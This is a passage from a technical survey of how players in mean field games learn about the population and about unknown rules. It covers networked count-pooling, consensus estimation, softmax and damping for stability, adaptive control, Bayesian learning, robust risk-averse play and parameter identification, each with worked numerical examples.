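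One player's history is just as unhelpful if players use different controls. In the relaxed equilibrium of İşeri and Bayraktar's two-place game, half the population stays in each place, so a player that relied only on its own history would conclude that everyone is in the same place as itself.

A more basic problem is that these learners do not drive in real traffic, where a driver's delay depends on the other cars. Benjamin and Abate (2026), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, object that such a method needs a way to produce payoffs for any population the player might imagine. The player's estimate of the population can also be wrong. If 60% of drivers use a tunnel and a newcomer uses it 10% of the time, a newcomer who relies on its own record will estimate 10%, which would be right only if everyone else behaved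 the same way. The single-path methods are therefore good for computing an equilibrium, much as İşeri and Bayraktar's trader reasons before the market opens, but they cannot discover what an unfamiliar population is doing.

### Pooling counts over a network

To estimate the population, players have to observe each other. Meynard's players can watch everyone else's path, but Benjamin and Abate's see only what is nearby. Benjamin and Abate's players move on a grid, learn in a single continuing run, and receive payoffs that depend on the other players' actual positions.

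At each step, a player counts the others on every square it can see. It sends its counts to the players within communication range and adds theirs to its own. It knows the total number of players, N, so it can work out how many nobody has counted, and it divides that number evenly among the unseen squares.

Suppose there are 100 players and ten squares, and a player sees 20, 10 and 0 players on three of them. It divides the remaining 70 equally among the seven unseen squares, giving 10 each. If a neighbour then reports 40 and 5 players on two more squares, the other five squares get 5 each. Players exchange only observed counts and fill in the gaps afterwards, so that they don't mistake each other's guesses for observations.

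Sometimes players can see certain individuals, for example through a satellite link, but not whole squares. They then need identity numbers to avoid counting anyone twice. A square where they have seen nobody may still be occupied, so in their estimate they spread the uncounted players over all squares.

Spreading the uncounted players evenly gives a poor estimate in games where players gather. If all 70 uncounted players are on one square, the first estimate puts only 10 there.

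Benjamin and Abate's players also exchange policies. After each round of learning, a player tries out its new policy, broadcasts the policy with its score, and adopts one of the policies it has heard about or keeps its own, with higher scores more likely to win. The main experiments use four tasks:

- In "cluster", players earn more when they gather, but nothing tells them where.
- In "target agreement", they earn more when many of them meet at the same one of several targets.
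- In "evade shark", they want to stay together and away from a shark, which heads for the most crowded square and occasionally takes a random step.
- In "push object", they must agree on a side from which to push an object to the edge of the grid.

There are two baselines. In the central one, all players copy a single learner's policy and know the true distribution. In the independent one, players don't observe or communicate with each other.

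On a grid of 100 × 100 squares, players with a network earned more than both baselines in the first two tasks. The independent players hardly improved, and in target agreement the central players hardly improved either. Exploitability did not differ significantly, because a player whose companions are scattered cannot gain much by changing its own behaviour. These two tasks do not test how well players estimate the population, because the policies depend only on a player's own position. The advantage must therefore come from exchanging policies.

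The other two tasks do use the estimate. Players with estimated distributions earned almost as much reward as players who saw the true distribution, and only those with short ranges did slightly worse at pushing the object. Either the estimates were good or the players hardly needed them. The second is plausible because players could always see the shark or the object, and a shark that swims towards the largest crowd reveals roughly where the crowd is. A better test would include players who exchange policies but have no population estimate.

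Benjamin and Abate also prove that a networked population improves faster, on average, than one with a central learner. The proof assumes that the players end up with one common policy and that the trial scores rank the policies correctly. The network then tends to pick an above-average policy, whereas the central learner's policy is only average because nobody compares it with others. A central learner that tried several policies and kept the best would have the same advantage. Correct ranking is also a strong assumption in a coordination game, where a good policy may score badly because nobody else is using it yet.

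### Agreeing on an average before it moves

If the population matters only through its average, players need to exchange just one number each. Rajabali and Malhamé (2023), in *Can mean field game equilibria amongst exchangeable agents survive under partial observability*, have fish schools in mind, where each fish tries to follow the school but sees only its neighbours. Every player begins with its own starting position as its estimate of the average starting position. It then keeps adjusting this estimate x̂ towards those of its neighbours:

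$$\frac{d\hat x_i}{dt}=r\sum_{j\text{ next to }i}(\hat x_j-\hat x_i).$$

Here r is the speed of communication relative to movement. When a player raises its estimate because of a neighbour, that neighbour lowers its own by the same amount, so the average of the estimates never changes. If the network is connected, all the estimates approach the true average starting position. Players know the rules of the game, so they can use these estimates to calculate where the average should be now.

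Meanwhile the population is moving. Let a be the rate at which a player would drift away from zero if it did nothing, and suppose that all players want to be exactly at the average. Errors about the starting position then grow at rate a as players carry them forward in time, while communication shrinks them at rate rλ₂. The number λ₂ measures how well connected the network is. The estimates improve only if

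$$r>\frac{a}{\lambda_2}.$$

On a ring, where each player hears from two neighbours, λ₂ = 4 sin²(π/N), which falls as 1/N². If everyone hears from everyone, λ₂ = N. For a = 1, the minimum speeds are:

| Number of players | On a ring | If all are linked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 253 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 25,330 | 0.001 |

A larger population makes the mean field approximation better, but it can make the mean field much harder to estimate. On a ring, for example, ten times as many players must communicate a hundred times as fast.

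The speed requirement disappears if each player wants to be at some fixed fraction of the average, such as 0.6 of it. This is only somewhat encouraging, because the average then shrinks towards zero by itself, and so does any error in estimating where it started.

The method uses only the players' starting positions. In a large population of N players, their individual shocks nearly cancel out, leaving an error with a variance of order 1/N. But if a common shock moved all the players in the same direction, communicating about starting positions would not reveal it.

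Players must also be willing to tell the truth. Rajabali and Malhamé compare players to users of navigation apps, who all benefit from shared information, and Benjamin and Abate focus on games in which players gain by coordinating. A driver who has found an empty road has less reason to report it, because other drivers may then take it too.

### Small errors and large jumps

Even a good estimate can lead to unstable behaviour. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Learning Mean-Field Games* for advertisers who bid repeatedly for space on web pages. They first tried the usual method of repeatedly finding the best response to the current population and then updating the population to follow it. They used Q-learning to find the response and had every player take the action with the highest Q-value. The population kept fluctuating, even with 10,000 learning steps in every round.

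Small errors in Q can have large effects when two actions are nearly tied. A player who splits ties evenly chooses each action half the time if their values are 1 and 1, but always chooses the first if the values are 1 and 0.999. An error of 0.001 in Q can therefore move half the population to a different action, which changes the payoffs and may reverse the ranking of the actions in the next round.

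Guo and colleagues replaced the highest-value rule with a *softmax*, which gives action i the probability

$$\frac{e^{cQ_i}}{\sum_j e^{cQ_j}}.$$

They used c = 4, which turns values of 1 and 0.99 into probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The bidding now settled after about ten rounds. Their method still needed a simulator that could return the next population for any policy, a requirement that the single-path methods later removed.

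Using a softmax does not always make the estimates settle. In İşeri and Bayraktar's two-place game, committing to place 1 pays 2 − 4m more than committing to place 0, where m is the share in place 1. With a softmax parameter of c = 4, a share of 0.51 produces a response of 0.46, then 0.65, and the swings grow. If the player instead moves its estimate only a fifth of the way towards each response, a weight of 0.2, the estimate goes from 0.51 to 0.50 in one step and stays there. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, prove a condition for games of this kind. In this game, it requires a weight below 2/(1 + c), or 0.4. They also show that damping cannot keep players at an even split if they prefer the more crowded place strongly enough, because any small majority then grows.

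The main alternatives today are fictitious play and *online mirror descent*. In online mirror descent, players add up the Q values from all rounds so far and apply a softmax to the total. An action that is better round after round eventually gets nearly all the probability, while a small lead in one round has little effect. Guo and Laurière report convergence proofs for related methods in continuous time when players dislike crowds. The discrete-time version needs its own conditions on the step size.

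These methods still need tuning. In a test by Laurière and colleagues with four connected rooms, the softmax without damping never seemed to converge. Damping and online mirror descent worked less well or failed when their rates were too high or too low.

### How many observations are enough?

If a player estimates the share in place 1 from n independent observations, the standard error is calculated as it is for N players tossing coins. For a share of 0.5, it is 1/(2√n), or 0.05 with 100 observations and 0.005 with 10,000. The player who switches places with probability 0.01 would need about a million steps of its own history to reach a standard error of 0.005.

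In the simpler two-place game, a player's payoff is minus the share of the population in its place. If the true share in place 1 is 0.49, place 1 is better by 0.02. With 100 observations, the player picks the wrong place about 42% of the time, and with 10,000, about 2%. When the share differs from one half by d, keeping the error rate near 2% takes about 1/d² observations, so halving d quadruples the data needed and halves the benefit of choosing correctly. At the equilibrium, d is zero, so neither place is better and more data cannot help the player choose.

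The population's behavior depends strongly on how the players' errors are related. If everyone relies on the same survey of 100 people, they all go to the same place, whether or not the survey is right. If each player takes its own sample of 100, about 58% choose place 1 and 42% choose place 0.

Independent errors therefore smooth the players' choices as a softmax would, and larger samples remove that smoothing. Suppose a tenth of the players reconsider at each step, each using its own new sample. The share of players in place 1 settles at one half when each sample has 100 observations. With samples of 10,000, nearly all the players who reconsider at the same step choose the same place, and the share ends up alternating between 0.47 and 0.53.

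## What if the rules of the game are unknown too?

A sample of other drivers shows where they are, but not what they want or how their cars respond. Q-learning doesn't need this knowledge because it learns which actions bring high rewards. It doesn't learn why they do, so its values may be useless if the rules change. İşeri and Bayraktar assumed that players know the rules of their mean field game, so that the player would not have to estimate other players' mistakes about the rules. Engineers who work on *adaptive control*, where a controller learns how a system responds while running it, had already found a case in which a player can safely ignore other players' mistakes.

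### Firms that estimate themselves and each other

Kizilkale and Caines (2012), in *Mean Field Stochastic Adaptive Control*, study players who each steer towards a target that depends on the average player. One application is production planning, where a firm's best output depends on the price, and the price depends on average output. If output is a single number x, firm i's output changes according to

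$$dx_i=(a_i x_i+b_i u_i)\,dt+\text{noise},$$

where u is the firm's effort. The firm pays Q_i times the squared distance between its output and the target, plus R times its squared effort, and it minimises the average of this cost over an infinitely long run. Firms differ in a, b and Q. A firm knows its own Q and the common R, but has to learn the rest while it operates:

1. It fits its own a and b to its record of output and effort. It uses *recursive weighted least squares*, which revises the fit with every new observation and weights the observations so that the estimates always settle down.
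2. It watches a random sample of other firms, including the effort each one makes, and fits their a and b in the same way.
3. From the efforts of each sampled firm it works out how much that firm minds missing the target, which gives the firm's Q.
4. It looks for the distribution of a, b and Q that makes the sampled values most probable (the *maximum likelihood* estimate).
5. It solves the known-parameter game for this distribution, which gives a forecast of the target, and then acts as if its estimates were exact.

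The resulting control is

$$u_i=-\frac{b_i}{R}\big(\Pi_i x_i+s_i\big)+\text{a small random push}.$$

The number Π determines how strongly the firm corrects its output, and s depends on where the target is heading.

The firm needs the random push because, under a perfectly regular control, different parameters can produce the same output. Suppose output changes from x to x′ = ax + bu at each step, and the firm always sets u = −0.5x. If a and b are both 1, output halves at every step. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, output also halves at every step, so the firm could watch forever without learning which pair is right. If it switched to u = −0.8x, 20% of output would remain after a step in the first case and 32% in the second. Random pushes let the firm tell the two pairs apart, and Kizilkale and Caines let their variance shrink like log k/√k, where k is time. The variance is 0.46 at time 100 and 0.09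 at time 10,000. It shrinks slowly enough for the firm's estimates to converge and fast enough that the pushes don't affect its long-run performance.

The theorem requires each firm's sample to grow without limit as the population grows, while the sample's share of the population shrinks to zero. A sample of √N firms is large enough, for example 100 out of 10,000 or 1,000 out of a million. Then, with probability one, every firm's estimates of its own a and b converge to the true values over time. Its estimate of the population's distribution converges as both time and the population grow. For every ε > 0 there is a population size above which no firm can lower its long-run average cost by more than ε, even if it knows every other firm's parameters and output. In the limit, the firms' costs are the same as if they had known all the parameters from the start.

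The theorem has these conditions:

- Random shocks hit the firms independently and have bounded variance.
- Every firm is able to steer its output, and all the parameters lie in a known, bounded set.
- The target does not react too strongly to the average. For identical firms with one-dimensional output, the condition holds if the target always moves by less than the average does.
- The parameters come from a known family of distributions with positive density everywhere in the set, and no two members of the family fit the true population equally well.

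Step 3 also requires an invertibility condition on b, which Kizilkale and Caines call "rather restrictive". Without it, a firm has to know how the other firms' Q is distributed.

These firms can ignore one another's mistakes because the population affects only their costs. A firm with a bad forecast aims at the wrong target, but its output still responds to effort according to the same a and b, so its rivals can estimate these correctly. The crop growers could not ignore one another's mistakes, because their mistaken forecasts changed the prices they were learning from.

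The long-run average understates the losses from learning. A firm that loses 10 a day for its first thousand days and 1 a day after that has the same long-run average as a firm that loses 1 a day from the start. After 10,000 days, the first firm's average loss is still 1.9 a day. The theorem is therefore little reassurance to a firm that might go bankrupt in its second year.

### Private signals about one unknown fact

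Sometimes a single unknown fact affects everyone. For example, firms may be developing a new phone without knowing what size buyers will like best. In *Bayesian Learning in Mean Field Games*, Shmaya and Ziliotto (2024) call this fact the state S. It never changes, and all players begin with the same *prior*, the probability distribution they assign to S before seeing any evidence. The prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

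Each player then receives its own stream of noisy signals. The running total Z of these signals follows dZ = S dt + σ dB, where B is a random noise that is independent across players. Players revise their beliefs with *Bayes' rule*, which multiplies the prior probability of each value by how well that value explains the evidence. At time t, a player whose total is z believes that S is normal with

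$$\text{mean } r_t(z)=\frac{z}{t+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{variance } \frac{\sigma^2}{t+\sigma^2}.$$

With σ = 1, a player whose signals total 6 by time 3 estimates S at 1.5, with a standard deviation of one half. The total z contains everything the player has learned, so the player can forget the individual signals and choose its control from the time, its position x and z.

The equilibrium combines one equation for the players' values with a whole family of equations for the population, one for every possible state s. For positions on a line, they are

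$$\begin{aligned}
-\partial_t u+H(t,z,x,\partial_x u)-r_t(z)\,\partial_z u-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\partial_{zz}u-\tfrac{\sigma'^2}{2}\partial_{xx}u&=\tilde F(t,z,x),\\
\partial_t m_s+\partial_x(\alpha\, m_s)+s\,\partial_z m_s-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\partial_{zz}m_s-\tfrac{\sigma'^2}{2}\partial_{xx}m_s&=0\quad\text{for every } s.
\end{aligned}$$

Here u is the expected remaining cost, H comes from choosing the best speed α, σ′ is the noise in movement, and m_s is the joint density of positions and signal totals if the state is s. F̃ is the crowding cost averaged over the player's current beliefs about s. The signal total z drifts at r_t(z), the rate the player expects, in the first equation and at the true rate s in the second.

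Each possible state s has its own population flow, so the states act like candidate populations. Shmaya and Ziliotto's players average costs over these flows, as İşeri and Bayraktar's player does, but they get their probabilities from evidence about the world, and these probabilities become more accurate over time.

A one-step version of the phone example shows what such a player has to think about. Suppose a firm's cost is the squared distance between its phone and the ideal s, minus half the average squared distance from the other firms' phones, so it wants both to please buyers and to stand out. If each firm has watched its signals until t = σ², the firms' estimates average only s/2, because the prior pulls them towards zero. In equilibrium, a firm with estimate r builds a phone of size 4r/3, and the average phone is 2s/3. The firm goes beyond its best estimate because it expects the other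 firms to fall short of the ideal and wants to be different from them.

Shmaya and Ziliotto assume that no firm sees the others' phones during this process, because a firm that saw the average phone size could multiply it by 1.5 and know s exactly. They also assume that players do not see their running costs, which could reveal the state too. Their model suits firms that develop products in secret better than it suits drivers.

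Shmaya and Ziliotto prove that an equilibrium exists if costs vary smoothly and the cost of control is strongly convex. They also prove that it is unique if players dislike crowds in the sense of Lasry and Lions. Guo and Laurière give the same result for games with known rules, provided that transitions do not depend on the population. Shmaya and Ziliotto require the dislike of crowds to hold separately for each value of S. They find this surprising because players never see S, so one might have expected a condition on players' beliefs instead.

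The proof works because the beliefs are right on average. Among the cases in which a player has the total z, each state occurs exactly as often as that player believes. Summing over players and states therefore cancels the beliefs and leaves a weighted sum of the crowd-aversion conditions for the separate states. This is not guaranteed if the population has a wrong prior or several different priors.

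### Not knowing where everybody started

Bertucci, in *Mean Field Games with Incomplete Information*, studies two models in which the unknown fact is the initial population distribution.

Bertucci's "blind" players assign a probability to each possible initial distribution of the population. They see neither the population nor their own payments, so these probabilities never change. Each possible distribution evolves under the control that all players use. An equilibrium still exists, but Bertucci's proof that it is unique requires a stricter condition than that players dislike crowds.

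Bertucci's example has two places, A and B, and players whose cost is the share of the population where they end up. They think it equally likely that the population starts evenly split and that everybody starts in A. In equilibrium the two places must have the same expected share, one half. That fixes the average over the two cases, but not the share in either case:

| Players in A who move | Players in B who move | Final share in A after an even start | Final share in A if all start there |
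|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Every mixture of these rows is an equilibrium too. With a known starting point, the final split would always be even.

The example depends on players ignoring evidence they have. A player who starts in B should know that not everybody is in A, yet still gives that case a probability of one half. A player who starts in A should raise the probability to two thirds, because starting in A is twice as likely if everybody is there. If the players make these corrections, only the middle row remains an equilibrium. The extra equilibria in this example therefore come from the players' failure to use Bayes' rule. This fits Shmaya and Ziliotto's result, where correct use of Bayes' rule made the equilibrium unique.

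In Bertucci's second model, players see what a player in any position would pay, and they discard the candidate populations that would have led to different payments. Suppose a city charges drivers only while more than half of them are in the centre. Three candidates start with 20%, 30% and 40% of drivers there, and each share grows by five percentage points an hour. If the true share started at 20%, drivers rule out the third candidate after three hours, when it would have reached 55% and triggered the charge, and the second after five hours. If every population led to different payments, they would know the population at once.

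All players see the same payments, so this information resembles common noise in that it arrives at unpredictable moments and changes everyone's plans at once. The mathematics is much harder than in the blind case. Bertucci derives a master equation for the value but leaves open whether it has a solution. If a solution exists, it is unique when payments depend only on the average position and meet a strict version of the crowd-aversion condition. For more general payments, Bertucci has only partial results.

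### Hedging instead of learning

A player who cannot learn can still protect itself. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) gives the example of a report that wrongly shows no infections in a population. People who trust the report see no reason to quarantine and are unprepared for the disease. The players in this model know the rules but distrust the reported starting distribution. They choose one control in advance for a list of possible starting distributions and never revise the probabilities.

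Averaging costs over the list may not protect them. Jeloka and colleagues consider a 99% chance that nobody is infected and a 1% chance of a small infected group. Suppose each person chooses what fraction of their time to spend outside. Staying at home costs 1 per unit of time. If there is an infected group, going out costs 50g per unit, where g is the average fraction of time that people spend outside. Even if everybody is always out, the expected cost of going out is only 0.5 per unit, so everyone goes out all the time. If there is an infected group, each person then loses 50 per unit.

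Jeloka and colleagues replace the average with a *convex risk measure*, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. One such measure is

$$\frac1\lambda\log \mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda\,\cdot\,\text{cost}}\big],$$

where a larger λ means more caution. Such a measure always has a second interpretation. The player imagines an opponent who may change the probabilities to make things worse, but who pays a penalty for moving them far from the original ones.

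With λ = 0.1, people in the infection example spend about 52% of their time outside, and each loses about 14 instead of 50 if the infection is real. The average loss rises from 0.50 to 0.61 because staying in is usually unnecessary. Hedging also partly undoes itself in a population, because going out becomes safer as others stay in more.

Players in the full model also make mistakes, choosing better actions more often but not always, as with a softmax. Jeloka and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and that both repeated responses and fictitious play converge to it. In their simulations, the resulting controls were much more robust to a wrong starting distribution than controls optimised for one particular distribution.

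### An analyst who watches from outside

In other work, the players know the rules and an outside analyst has to infer them. *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) considers a family of games that differ in a parameter θ, such as how much people dislike crowds. The analyst tries to infer θ from the population distribution, observed at some or all dates in one or more independent runs of the game. Common noise makes every run different even though θ is the same.

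Let q(θ) be the analyst's prior and Γ_θ(ξ) the likelihood of observing the flow ξ if the parameter is θ. After N runs, Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the revised probabilities:

$$\bar q_N(\theta)=\frac{q(\theta)\,\prod_{n=1}^N\Gamma_\theta(\xi^n)}{\int q(\theta')\,\prod_{n=1}^N\Gamma_{\theta'}(\xi^n)\,d\theta'}.$$

For example, suppose θ has two equally probable values, "mild" and "strong" dislike of crowds, and the probability of an evenly spread beach is 20% if the dislike is mild and 60% if it is strong. One day with an evenly spread beach raises the probability of "strong" to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%.

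Γ is hard to calculate because the flow depends on the equilibrium, and every θ has a different one. Trying ten values for each of ten parameters would mean solving ten billion games. Lambrecht and Laurière instead solve one larger game. At its start, θ is drawn at random from the prior and every player sees the result, so no player is uncertain about θ. θ then remains part of each player's state, like a type, and a control may depend on it. All players have the same θ in any one run, so this is not a population of mixed types.

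An equilibrium of the larger game contains an equilibrium for almost every θ. The most a player can gain by switching strategies in the larger game is the prior-weighted average of the most it could gain in each separate game. At equilibrium this average is zero, and since none of the separate gains can be negative, they must all be zero, except perhaps on a set of parameters with probability zero. The guarantee is weaker for an approximate solution. If the average gain is 0.01, players could still gain 1 on a set of parameters with prior probability 1%.

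In practice, Lambrecht and Laurière use fictitious play to train one neural network that represents the control for all values of θ. They then simulate many runs with different θ and train a second network on these runs to estimate Γ. After that, they only need to apply Bayes' rule to each new set of observations.

They tested this on two simulated games with unknown payoffs:

- In a version of the Beach Bar game with seven positions and a bar that never closes, the unknown θ is the strength of players' dislike of crowds, between 0 and 2.5. With 100 runs, the most probable θ was close to the truth even when the analyst saw only five of the 20 dates.
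- In an entertainment district with nine locations, the analyst has to find how attractive each location is and how much people mind congestion. A single run was enough to recover the layout in all three test cases. (The prior of the main version makes the nine attractions add up to one, so only eight of them are free.)

The method was more accurate than an earlier one that also uses data on players' actions. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the earlier one was not built for common noise, and Lambrecht and Laurière had to adapt it by averaging the noise away. The simulated players also followed an equilibrium of a game from the analyst's own family of games, which real people may not do. Lambrecht and Laurière also applied the method to an epidemic model and to public data from the French electricity market, but they describe the electricity model as deliberately stylised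 and do not claim that it predicts anything.

The analyst can also construct a control by averaging the equilibrium controls for all θ, weighted by the posterior probabilities of θ. In the beach example, this did worse than using the control for the most probable θ. Lambrecht and Laurière think this happened because their estimates of Γ were not sharp enough. Another likely reason is that averaging controls that are each good in their own game need not give a control that is good in any of the games. An analyst who wanted to join the game without knowing θ should average the payoffs over θ and then find the best control, as İşeri and Bayraktar's player does with candidate populations.

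### Not knowing what matters about the crowd

Kizilkale and Caines's firms know that only average output matters to them. Makkar and colleagues consider an analyst who does not know which summary of the population matters. They assume that payoffs and transitions depend on the population only through a short list of numbers

$$m=\sum_{x,a}\nu(x,a)\,f(x,a),$$

where ν(x, a) is the share of players who are in state x and take action a. The analyst has to learn the function f, along with the payoffs and transitions.

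In the test game, players choose routes from five origins to five destinations through two layers of four junctions each. There are 25 trips and 16 routes for each trip, or 400 combinations, but only 56 road segments. Travel time depends on how many players use each segment, so 56 counts are enough to determine it. The analyst isn't told which segments a route uses.

The data are logs of past play. Each log records one player's path and payoffs, along with a sample of what the others were doing at each step. The analyst cannot run experiments and so knows little about populations unlike those in the logs. For example, if hardly anyone used a bridge, the logs do not show how badly it would jam if many people did.

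The method of Makkar and colleagues therefore looks for a policy whose exploitability it can bound, by evaluating the policy pessimistically and possible deviations optimistically. Suppose the data imply that a policy earns at least 0.60 when everyone uses it, and that no deviation from it could earn more than 0.75. Its exploitability is then at most 0.15. Another policy might earn anything from 0.50 to 0.90, and deviations from it might earn up to 0.90, so its bound is 0.40. The method would choose the first policy, although the second might be better.

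Makkar and colleagues prove a bound on exploitability for a finite amount of logged data. The logs must cover the chosen policy and a nearly best response to it, but not every deviation. The bound includes an additional error because the logs contain only samples of the population. The proof also assumes that the true game is on a finite list of candidates, that payoffs and transitions are Lipschitz in m, and that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

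In the routing game, the network that learned a short summary predicted payoffs better, and produced policies closer to equilibrium, than networks with the same size and training budget that did not fully use this structure. With a lot of data, it performed almost as well as a network that received the true population distribution. The test covers only a single step, so it does not show whether errors in the summary build up over a longer game.

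### Different rules can produce the same flow

More data of the same kind will not always reveal the rules. Suppose people choose between two places, and m is the share in place 1. Under rule A, place 1 is better than place 0 by 0.6 − m. Under rule B, it is better by 1.2 − 2m. In both cases the places are equally good when m = 0.6, so an analyst sees 60% of people in place 1 every day. Now the city introduces a fee of 0.3 for place 1:

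| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Share in place 1 before the fee | 60% | 60% |
| Share in place 1 after a fee of 0.3 | 30% | 45% |

Rule B is rule A with all payoffs doubled. The doubling doesn't change anyone's choice until the city adds a fee in fixed units.

A parameter is *identified* if no other value would produce the same observations. Lambrecht and Laurière define this for games with common noise, where two parameters are indistinguishable if they give every possible flow the same probability. They prove that, even when the parameter is not identified, the equilibrium for any parameter that explains the observations is also an equilibrium of the true game. This holds if the transitions are known, the analyst sees states and actions at every date, and the common noise can be worked out from those observations. In the example, an analyst who wrongly picks rule B still predicts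 60% correctly. The theorem does not cover the fee, because the fee changes the game.

The transitions have to be known because they can affect behavior in the same way as preferences. If nobody ever goes to place 1, people may dislike it, or the bridge to it may be closed. Improving the place would help only in the first case.

Variation helps the analyst tell rule A from rule B if the analyst knows its size. If sunshine adds 0.1 to the value of place 1, the share of players there rises to 70% under rule A and to 65% under rule B. But if the effect of sunshine is unknown too, a share of 70% could also come from rule B with an effect of 0.2. In their beach game, Lambrecht and Laurière avoid this problem by fixing the payoff that a player loses for each step away from the bar. They then measure the dislike of crowds relative to that loss.

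Players who learn only from their own payoffs cannot tell the two rules apart either. With 60% of the population in place 1, a player who tries both places finds them equally good under either rule. Kizilkale and Caines's firms could learn about their own equipment by giving it random pushes, but one player's experiments do not change m, so that player cannot learn how payoffs depend on m. The city can tell the rules apart by charging a trial fee, because the fee affects everybody. A fee of 0.1 would lower the share in place 1 to 50% under rule A and to 55% under rule B.
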